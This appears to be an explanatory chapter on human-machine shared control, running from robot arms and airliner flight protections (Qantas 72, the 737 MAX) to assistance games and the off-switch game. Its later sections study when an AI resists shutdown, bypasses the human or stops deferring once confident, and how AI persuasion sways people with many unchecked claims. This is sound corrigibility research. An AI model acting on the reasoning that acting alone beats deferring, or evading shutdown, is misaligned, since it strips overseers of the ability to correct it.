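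Dragan and Srinivasa tested aggressive and timid help on eight students, who used their own body movements to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects. When the robot guessed the wrong object, tasks took 30.1 seconds longer on average. Aggressive help was faster for every student when the task was hard and the guess was right, but timid help was better whenever the guess was wrong. They calculated that aggressive help would be more efficient overall only if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time.

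That threshold comes from eight students and one robot, so it is unlikely to hold for cars, but any machine that helps by guessing must have some threshold of this kind. Some students said they preferred timid help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that it had taken over.

#### When the average is worse than either command

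Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. The driver steers 10 degrees left, and the machine steers 10 degrees right. Either command would clear the obstacle. If left is negative and α is 0.5, the result is:

u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0

Suppose the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle while the machine steers 10 degrees right. If α, the machine's share of control, is 0.5, the two inputs cancel and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Reducing α to 0.2 steers the car 6 degrees left, which may not be enough. With α still at 0.5, the driver would have to steer 30 degrees left to get the 10 degrees they wanted.

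Dragan and Srinivasa proved that when a robot blends a person's commands with the machine's, the person can always get it moving again unless the machine exactly cancels every possible command. The driver here could escape by steering harder, but may not realize this in the second before the crash.

This problem is central to the roboticist Pete Trautman's criticism of blending. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) proved that averaging is in general not the best choice when the person or the machine has more than one plausible plan. The average includes only each side's highest-ranked plan, so it leaves out the machine's second-ranked plan, which might have suited the person perfectly.

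His repair is to keep all the plans and score them together. In a simplified version, the machine rates each route for safety and efficiency, then multiplies the rating by a measure of how well the route agrees with the person's command:

score = rating × exp(−(difference in degrees)² / 2γ)

The constant γ sets how much disagreement matters. Suppose it is 100, and the machine rates the right-hand route at 0.6, the left-hand route at 0.4 and the route through the obstacle at zero. The driver steers 10 degrees left. The right-hand route differs by 20 degrees and scores 0.6 × exp(−2), or about 0.08. The left-hand route matches exactly and scores 0.4, so the car goes left. If the driver is looking at a phone and steers straight ahead, both routes differ by 10 degrees. The right-hand route then scores about 0.36 and the left-hand route about 0.24, so the car goes right.

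The criticism applies to some blending systems more than others. In Dragan and Srinivasa's design, the machine's command is based on a prediction of what the person wants, so if the driver turns left, the machine should plan a route to the left as well. Trautman objects that such a system uses the person's input twice, once to choose the machine's plan and again in the average, which is statistically unsound. He is right, but double counting mainly gives the person's command too much weight, which seems less serious than hitting the obstacle. Wrong predictions are a bigger problem for Dragan and Srinivasa's design, and their system sometimes made them.

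Designers could also keep the average and make the machine ignore any unsafe command. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that this rule causes new failures. The rule protects a driver who looks up from a book, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. But a driver trying to join heavy traffic may know from eye contact that someone will let them in, while the machine finds no route that is safe enough, so the rule leaves the car stuck. Under Trautman's method the car could merge if the machine had given the gap at least a low rating, but not if it had rated the gap at zero, because no amount of agreement could raise that score.

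These cases are thought experiments, and Trautman acknowledges that he ran no experiments for the 2015 paper. In *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock*, Trautman (2017) overstates his case when he claims that the older methods can only freeze or collide if the person and the robot choose opposite sides of an obstacle. His 2016 paper lists another option, in which the machine stops helping and leaves the person in charge.

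Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, build on that option. Their system learns to recognise decision points, such as two ways round an obstacle, and gives the person more authority there. Averaging is still common, and according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), blending often begins with it, though other researchers have applied Trautman's framework to wheelchairs. Many newer methods also model the person's intent as a bell curve centred on their current command, which cannot represent a person who might go either way.

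### Freedom inside fixed limits

When the person's and the machine's inputs are averaged, the machine affects every command. Aircraft makers often prefer flight envelope protection, which intervenes only when pilots approach the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which the aircraft can fly safely.

In *Out of Control*, Kelly writes that the Airbus A320's computer prevents the plane from banking more than 67 degrees or pointing its nose up or down more than 30 degrees, and that pilots can't override it. He contrasts it with the Boeing 747. He writes that British Airways pilots had to override the 747's computer six times in 1989 after it mistakenly reduced engine power.

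Airbus's operating manual for the A320 confirms that full sidestick deflection banks the aircraft to 67 degrees and no further. Moving the stick left or right sets how fast the aircraft rolls. Up to 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft holds its angle when the pilot lets go. Beyond that, it rolls back to 33 degrees unless the pilot keeps the stick over. In a level turn, the load on the wings is the aircraft's weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle. At 67 degrees, that is about 2.56 times the weight, close to the 2.5 g that the computers allow when the flaps are up. American regulators have required later Airbus models to let pilots reach at least 65 degrees of bank.

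The nose-up limit is 30 degrees, falling to 25 with the flaps fully extended and lower still at low speed. The nose-down limit is 15 degrees, so Kelly is only partly right about pitch.

He is also only partly right that there is no override. In normal operation, a pilot can't exceed the limits by pulling harder on the stick. But a button on the thrust levers disconnects the automatic thrust, which is the closest A320 equivalent to what happened on the 747s. Pilots can also remove many of the flight limits by switching off the units that feed data to the computers. Airbus computers follow sets of rules called laws. On the larger A330, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, "normal law" applies all the protections. After certain failures, the computers switch to "alternate law", which drops some protections, and after further failures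 to "direct law", which has none. The A320 has a similar arrangement.

In December 2014 the European Aviation Safety Agency told A320 crews when to use those switches. A month earlier, sensors on a Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320, had frozen during the climb from Bilbao. The computers wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and pushed the nose down. The agency warned in an emergency directive that in the worst case even a stick held fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. It told crews to switch off two of the three air data units, which puts the computers into alternate law. Pilots can therefore override the A320's computers, but they have to know which switches to press, and they lose other protections when they do.

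The limits also help pilots. In January 2009 an A320 lost almost all its thrust after hitting geese, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The captain pulled the stick fully back just before touchdown, and the computers kept the wings from stalling. They also reduced his last nose-up commands, so the plane hit the water with its nose a little lower than he had commanded.

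#### Boeing's softer limits

Boeing chose limits that a pilot can override. On the 777, which entered service in 1995, the control wheel pushes back when the aircraft banks more than 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies enough force can keep rolling the aircraft. Similar forces oppose a pilot who flies too slowly or too fast, and the pilot can disconnect the flight computers' protections with a switch.

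Supporters of soft limits argue that an emergency may call for more than the designers allowed. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell about 30,000 feet out of control over the Pacific. Its crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, which bent the wings permanently but saved everyone on board. An A320 in normal law would have limited the pull to 2.5 g. Airbus's defenders can answer that the A320's computers would have resisted the roll that began the dive, and that they let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick fully back at once, without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling.

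Both arguments are reasonable, and accident records can't easily settle which is right, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many ways besides their limits. Hard limits are better when the computer can reliably calculate where safe flight ends and the pilot might not know. Soft limits are better when that calculation may be wrong, or when exceeding the limit is less dangerous than staying within it.

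### Pushing on the same wheel

A 777 pilot can feel the computer's input through the force on the control wheel. Haptic shared control extends this idea to ordinary steering. A motor turns the wheel the driver is holding, so the driver feels every correction and can give way to it or resist.

This is averaging in a different form. As a rough model, treat the driver's arms as a spring with stiffness K_h that pulls the wheel towards the driver's chosen angle, θ_h. The motor is another spring, with stiffness K_m, that pulls it towards the machine's angle, θ_m. The wheel settles where the two pulls balance:

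θ = (K_h·θ_h + K_m·θ_m) / (K_h + K_m)

This is the blending formula with α = K_m / (K_h + K_m). If the springs are equally stiff, the car in the earlier example still heads for the obstacle, but the driver can now feel the motor pulling right and tense their arms. If that makes their arms three times as stiff as the motor, the wheel settles at (3 × (−10) + 10) / 4 = −5, or 5 degrees left. The driver can thus change α without knowing the formula.

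Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA described a similar relationship in 2003, in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*. The H stands for horse. With a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely. With a loose rein, the horse follows the path and avoids trees by itself, and the rider can look at a map but still feels what the horse is doing. Flemisch and colleagues proposed that vehicles let people move between these two levels of control. A car could treat a firm grip on the wheel as a tight rein and a light grip as a loose one.

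Comparing the machine to a horse helps illustrate variable authority, but it makes the machine seem more capable than it is. A horse sees trees well and has its own reasons to avoid them, whereas a lane-keeping system may follow an outdated lane marking through roadworks.

#### Driving experiments

Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie (2005) tested shared steering on 11 people in a driving simulator with a motorised steering wheel. When the motor helped them follow the lane, they followed it at least 30% more accurately. In other trials with the motor's help, they needed to look at the road 29% less, or responded to a sound 18 milliseconds faster.

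Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer (2012) compared how 42 drivers steered through simulated curves with and without haptic guidance. With guidance, their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller, and they reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often. But when the automation drove alone, the largest deviation was 35% smaller than under manual driving, so the drivers made the automation less accurate while it was working. The case for sharing control therefore depends on how well the driver copes when the automation fails, which these figures don't measure.

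Bastiaan Petermeijer, Abbink and Joost de Winter (2015) tested how drivers steer after guidance suddenly fails. In a simulator, 32 people drove without help, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two systems that gave guidance only when the car was more than half a metre off course. Near the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning. Drivers steered worse for a short time after losing continuous guidance, but not after losing the half-metre systems, presumably because they had been doing most of the steering themselves with those systems. All the systems prevented errors larger than 0.7 metres, but continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre of the lane.

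A designer therefore has to choose between more precise driving and keeping the driver in practice. The aftereffects in this experiment were brief, but the drives were also short, so the experiment can't show how relying on guidance for years would affect a driver.

Guidance that stays on but is wrong may be more dangerous than guidance that disappears. Jeroen van Oosterhout and colleagues (2015) studied inaccurate guidance in a remote assembly task, not in driving. Fourteen people used a control arm to fit parts together in a virtual environment while guidance forces pushed them towards the correct position or one slightly off. Accurate guidance helped, but inaccurate guidance could make performance worse, depending on the size and direction of the error, mostly because parts jammed. The researchers also varied how clearly people could feel contact between the parts, and found no evidence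 that a clearer feel helped them detect or cope with bad guidance.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its flight computers pushed the nose down twice. The weather was clear, and the pilots were flying normally. The computers had acted on false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle is too large, so in normal law, the standard control mode, the computers push the nose down if the angle passes a threshold.

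The A330 has three sensors for the angle of attack, each connected to its own data unit. According to the ATSB, the computers compared the three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the new readings for 1.2 seconds and used a stored value instead. This filtered out a single false spike. But the first data unit had begun to send many spikes, probably because it was attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another. If a spike arrived 1.2 seconds after an earlier one, just as the computers stopped using the stored value, they could accept it as genuine. The false angle was about 50 degrees, while the true angle in cruise is typically 2 or 3.

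The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the bad data began, and the captain took manual control. Two minutes later the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second drop came less than three minutes later, and again the stick had no effect at first. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

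The pilots had little chance of working out what the computers were doing. Like most airliners, the A330 did not display the angle of attack. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, though an aircraft is unlikely to be flying too slowly and too fast at once. Buttons on the overhead panel could switch off each half of the faulty data unit, but the first fault message concerned only the navigation half. The other half, which supplied the angle of attack, kept sending false readings marked as valid. The crew consulted the airline's maintenance staff by satellite phone, who noticed that the messages all involved the first data unit but could not recommend any action at that point. Airbus issued a procedure for the fault only after the accident.

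The upset was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Certification rules allow a failure this serious up to about once in 10 million hours. The ATSB did not conclude that the protection was a mistake, and Airbus redesigned the filter so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another accident. Protection against stalls, which can kill everyone on board, is probably worth one upset in 28 million hours, though nobody can count the stalls it has prevented.

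### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Flight 72 knew that their aircraft had flight envelope protection, but the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, had never been told about the system that was pushing their aircraft's nose down.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. To make it handle like the older models, Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first planned to limit each movement to 0.6 degrees, but later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system would also work at low speed.

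MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Flight 610 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS began pushing the nose down once the crew raised the flaps. The captain could interrupt it with a switch on his control column that moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and soon afterwards the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

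On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric motor from moving the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because pilots would probably be pulling back when the system was supposed to work. A pilot who pulled back out of years of habit would no longer have stopped the motor.

In 2016, the US regulator had agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing reasoned that pilots didn't need to know the cause of a fault, because the existing procedure was to cut power to the stabiliser motor whenever it moved by itself. The argument had some merit, since a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the crash, used the cut-off switches and reached their destination. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The official investigators concluded that the missing information made it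 harder for crews to respond, and that relying on one sensor made the system vulnerable.

Telling pilots about MCAS was also not enough to prevent a crash. Boeing and the regulator described the fault to airlines in November 2018. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-off switches to disconnect power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

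The regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the column.

### What sharing depends on

These cases suggest that each side needs a way to sense what the other is trying to do. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) similarly require that people and AI systems have "mutually compatible representations". The captain of Flight 72 and his computers had incompatible ones, because he could see level flight on the standby instruments while the computers were acting as if the wing were about to stall.

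The machine also needs to interpret the person's resistance. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, students whose robot headed for the wrong object quickly moved against it. This lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them. An aircraft can't safely use the same rule, because a frightened pilot may also pull back during a real stall, when lowering the nose is the right response. Resistance is evidence that the machine may be wrong, but it is weaker evidence in situations where people are often wrong. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) accordingly recommends that the machine's share of control should depend on its confidence in the user as well as in itself.

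Even with good communication, some disagreements remain, so designers have to decide beforehand who prevails. On the A320, for example, the two pilots' sidesticks are not connected, and if both pilots move them at once, the computers add the two commands together. If one pilot pushes fully forward and the other pulls fully back, the commands cancel out and the pitch doesn't change, which is also why the car hit the obstacle. Airbus therefore added a spoken warning and a button on each stick that gives its pilot sole control. This rule is simple enough to use in an emergency, and both pilots learn it. The MAX also had a rule, since the cut-off switches always overrode MCAS, but the Lion Air pilots didn't know that an automated system was opposing them.

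Finally, the machine's authority should match the reliability of its data. With a single sensor, a computer needs other information to tell a false reading from a true one. When two sensors disagree, it can't tell which is right, so the revised MCAS stays off. With three, a computer can outvote one bad sensor, but only if the other two are sound. On the Lufthansa A321, two sensors froze at almost the same angle and outvoted the one that was working. On Flight 72, two of the three values were correct throughout, but the filter still let the false one through.

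Adding sensors solves only part of the problem, so designers can also limit how far, how often and how long a machine may act on what it senses, to give a person time to correct it. A camera that sometimes misreads worn lane markings may be reliable enough for a system that nudges the steering wheel, but not for one that holds the wheel against the driver's effort to turn it.

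## How a person and an AI system share decisions

A lane-keeping system can assume that the driver wants to stay on the road. An AI assistant that books travel or edits documents often has no such fixed goal, because its user can't spell out everything they want. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the user says and does, and decide how far to act on a guess before asking.

### Assistance games

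*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a mathematical model of this situation, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's goal, but only the human knows that goal at the start. The robot begins with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions.

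Suppose a traveller cares mainly about price or mainly about quiet, and her AI assistant starts out considering the two equally likely. If she turns down a cheap room above a nightclub, the assistant should raise its probability that she cares mainly about quiet. Its only reward is hers, so it can't gain when she loses, but it can still guess wrong about what she wants.

The assistance game extends inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a goal that would explain it. That method assumes the person acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person in an assistance game can do better by teaching the machine what she wants. For example, a traveller might reject a room she would have accepted on her own, to show the assistant her taste before it books her next ten trips.

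Finding the best strategy for both players is hard because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have and everything it might learn later. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games where one move can reveal the human's goal. Someone building with blocks may have two equally good first moves, one that fits only their intended design and one that also fits others. If they choose the first, a robot built to expect such hints knows the goal after one step, whereas standard inference from behaviour would leave it unsure.

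Larger problems are also becoming manageable. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) demonstrated AssistanceZero, an assistant for the building game Minecraft, on a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient procedures that let a human and an assistant both learn to play nearly as well as possible over repeated interactions, although few real users are likely to follow their half.

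### The off-switch game

The best-known assistance game contains a single decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve that objective while off. The robot in the paper instead pursues whatever the human values, but is unsure what that is.

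The robot can take a planned action immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also defer by announcing the action and letting the human either approve it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human always judges correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
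|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting alone because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is nearly sure the action is good.

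Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the action, deferring is worth:

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.2 × ε × (−20) = 8 − 12ε

Deferring is worth more than acting alone, which is worth 4, only while the human's error rate ε is below 1/3. If the human is wrong 25% of the time, deferring is worth 5 and the robot should still ask, but at 40% it is worth 3.2 and the robot does better alone.

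Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which human mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human approves an action of value U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. If β is 10, the human wrongly refuses the good action 27% of the time but wrongly approves the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring to the human is worth about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, the robot's choice depends only on five statistics.

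Some people should not be able to switch off an AI system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off button would be irresponsible. But a system that assesses a person's judgement before obeying the off switch could also overrule a competent adult whom it mistook for a poor judge. Under this arrangement, the human has authority only for as long as the system rates their judgement highly enough.

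Certainty also weakens the incentive to defer. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring to a human with error rate ε is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so it should defer only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. Once the robot is completely sure, deferring can't help, and any chance of human error makes it worse than acting alone.

Designers can make a robot too uncertain about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what the human wants can't pick a sensible action to propose.

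### Why a machine might stop deferring

The robot's incentive to defer depends on whether its programmers described the human's possible goals correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how one wrong sign can undermine this incentive. A robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ. For half of all users θ is 0 and the gamble gains 2, while for the rest θ is 1 and it loses 50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has mistakenly typed 2 + 52θ.

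The faulty robot values the gamble at 2 or 54, depending on θ, so it prefers the gamble to the safe option whatever the human says. In 5% of cases, the person it works for will lose 50, so the average result is at best 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. A shutdown command makes no difference, because the robot calculates that shutting down would only lose value.

This robot may be quite uncertain about θ, but that uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a comic version, in which an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

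Carey also tried a robot hard-coded to obey the shutdown command. The average result rose to 0.9, because nine robots in ten score 1 and the human shuts down the tenth. The losses returned if the robot could take a route that gave the human no chance to press the button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down didn't help either, because it then shut down even when it was working properly. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on something small enough to verify, such as one module of code, rather than on a flawless model of human values. That seems right, for much the same reason that a file permission is more dependable than an agent's training.

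Designers can reduce the risk by including too much, rather than too little, in a robot's model of what the human cares about. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot obeys too little if its model omits something the human cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant extras. However, including extras would not have caught the plus-sign error that Carey describes.

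Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises the related objection that an AI unsure of its goal may do better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. This is harmless if it has learned the right goal, but if its starting assumptions were wrong, it may be confident in the wrong goal and no longer open to correction.

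The Alignment Forum post *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument Against the Utility Uncertainty Approach to Alignment* disputes how much this counts against building uncertain machines. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in a comment that uncertainty doesn't by itself keep an AI correctable after it has taken in all the evidence. Designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers expect that to be very difficult and had hoped a correctable AI would make it unnecessary. Christiano's point seems to rule out using uncertainty in place of an off switch, but it leaves open whether uncertainty is useful alongside one.

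An AI that correctly models a human's goals may still avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen even when the human is perfectly rational, if each knows things the other doesn't. For example, a coding agent may know that a test failed because a server was down, while the programmer sees only the failure and would reject the change. Here the agent could explain the failure, provided that the programmer can check the explanation.

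Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI that asks its user before acting may misread the answer. In one example, an assistant estimates that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because asking adds so little, it stops being worthwhile if the assistant misreads more than about 1.2% of answers. Neth also points out that an AI built to give extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information, because the information could mislead it.

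A deeper objection is that a person may have no definite goal for the AI to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games allow for doubt about which utility function (a consistent score for every outcome) a person has, but not about whether the person has one. A traveller may prefer quiet on Monday and a bargain on Tuesday, with no stable rule behind either choice. An assistant can still help her, but "the human's goal" is then a simplification that the designers chose.

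*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an alternative to relying on an agent's uncertainty about what the human wants. It ranks the agent's aims in strict order, so that no amount of success at a lower aim can make up for a loss on a higher one. If accepting correction ranks above the task, the agent has a reason to defer even without that uncertainty.

### The Oversight Game

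AI agents in use today have to choose between acting and asking, as Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's requests for clarification show. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study this choice without trying to learn what the human wants. They add a control layer to a trained agent that nobody can modify. At each step, the layer chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or check. If the layer asks and the human checks, the human can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

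The human therefore can't stop an agent that has decided to act. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to find out what would lead an agent to defer anyway.

Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some point, the human doesn't lose. The theorem requires a "Markov potential game", in which the two players' expected long-run rewards have this form:

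agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's behaviour

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour

Both lines contain the same Φ. If the agent gains by switching from asking to acting, Φ must have risen, because the agent can't affect its other term. The rise in Φ benefits the human equally, but the human could still lose through their own second term. Overman and Bayati therefore also assume that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less often, which they call the ask-burden assumption. This assumption would fail for a trainee who learns the job by answering the agent's questions, unless Φ already counted that benefit.

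The proof is sound, but the result follows largely from the assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so that the agent can't gain unless the human does too. Overman and Bayati present the assumptions as a specification for designers to meet, not as a description of agents in general.

They also give a weaker guarantee for cases where the two rewards differ. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared reward at every step, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ) when the agent gains by acting, where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40, which is 400 times the permitted difference at a single step, so small disagreements could add up to a large loss in a long task.

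A second theorem applies when the shared reward penalises unsafe actions, asking and checking. Under this theorem, if any pair of strategies avoids every unsafe action, one such pair does so with the least possible oversight. Someone first has to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. This is easy for a grid containing lava, one of Overman and Bayati's test environments, but much harder for a company's email.

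A more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an agent uses tools on vague instructions. In one, it has to give guests access to a smart lock without knowing exactly who is on the list or how long they are staying. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, and its overseer checked 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively.

However, the overseer was also a language model. In the scenarios, the next step was always safe when the AI asked and the overseer checked, so the overseer never approved a bad action. The test shows that two models can learn when to involve each other, but a person worn down by permission prompts is very different from a model overseer. Overman and Bayati leave trials with people to future work.

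### Supervising a machine or working alongside it

In both games, the machine does the task and the human judges the result. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, compare this kind of supervision with human–machine teaming, in which both contribute to the task. They focus on systems built on foundation models. These general-purpose models are trained on vast amounts of data, and their behaviour can vary even when the input doesn't. Drawing on defence and security, they argue that control is better understood as something people and machines produce together than as the work of a human supervisor alone.

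The case for teaming is strongest when a supervisor can't say in advance what normal behaviour looks like. A person who drafts half of a report with an AI system knows where the weak passages are, while a supervisor who receives only the finished text has to find them. But the person and the system still need a rule for disagreements, just as two pilots do. Calling the machine a teammate, which Shneiderman opposes, can make such a rule seem unnecessary.

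### Whether people and AI do better together

Sharing a decision doesn't guarantee a better one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis compared the combination with whichever did better alone.

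On average, people and AI systems working together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They fell short of the better of the two on decision tasks, such as sorting or diagnosing. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content than on decision tasks, but content-creation tasks supplied only about a tenth of the results.

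Whether working together improved accuracy also depended on who was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. If people overruled the AI on ten reviews in every hundred and were right about only three of them, accuracy would fall from 73% to 69%. The bird experts presumably had a better sense of when the AI was wrong.

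The technology in these experiments is now outdated, since most of them used systems that gave a label or a score and left the final decision to a person. The pattern is still a concern, because if people help mainly where they are better than the AI, their involvement will reduce accuracy in more decisions as AI improves.

A person and an AI system can do worse together than the system does alone, even when they can converse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a control group using their usual methods. Participants often left out important details or didn't adopt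 the model's correct suggestions. The models are now old, but a newer one still needs the user to mention the right symptom or has to ask about it.

Tools that let a person and an agent plan together have had more encouraging results, though measured against a different standard. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2025), agents that could consult a user while working produced better results than fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons on travel planning, 74% on analysing tables and 66% on writing up related research. Real users judged the results, and people may favour a plan they helped to write. The comparison also doesn't show whether the users would have done as well without an agent.

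Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI (2025) drafts a plan that the user can edit before the agent begins, and the agent can ask for help along the way. On a set of general research tasks, it succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help on only 10% of the tasks. This suggests a little information at the right moment can greatly improve an agent's success rate, but as in the Oversight Game, the user was a language model.

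Trials with professionals have had mixed results. In a randomised trial that METR reported in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. This shows that people can be badly wrong about whether a machine is helping them. In February 2026 METR reported newer data in which returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this estimate probably understated the benefit, because some programmers had become unwilling to work without AI, even for a study. The trials measured speed, so they don't show whether programmer and AI together made better decisions.

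### When the AI shapes the person's judgement

Planning together also gives an AI system more chances to change the person's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models can do this, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

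The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

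The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its messages to about 55 words and delayed them by about 90 seconds. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 when it answered almost instantly with 294 words per message. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had made things up.

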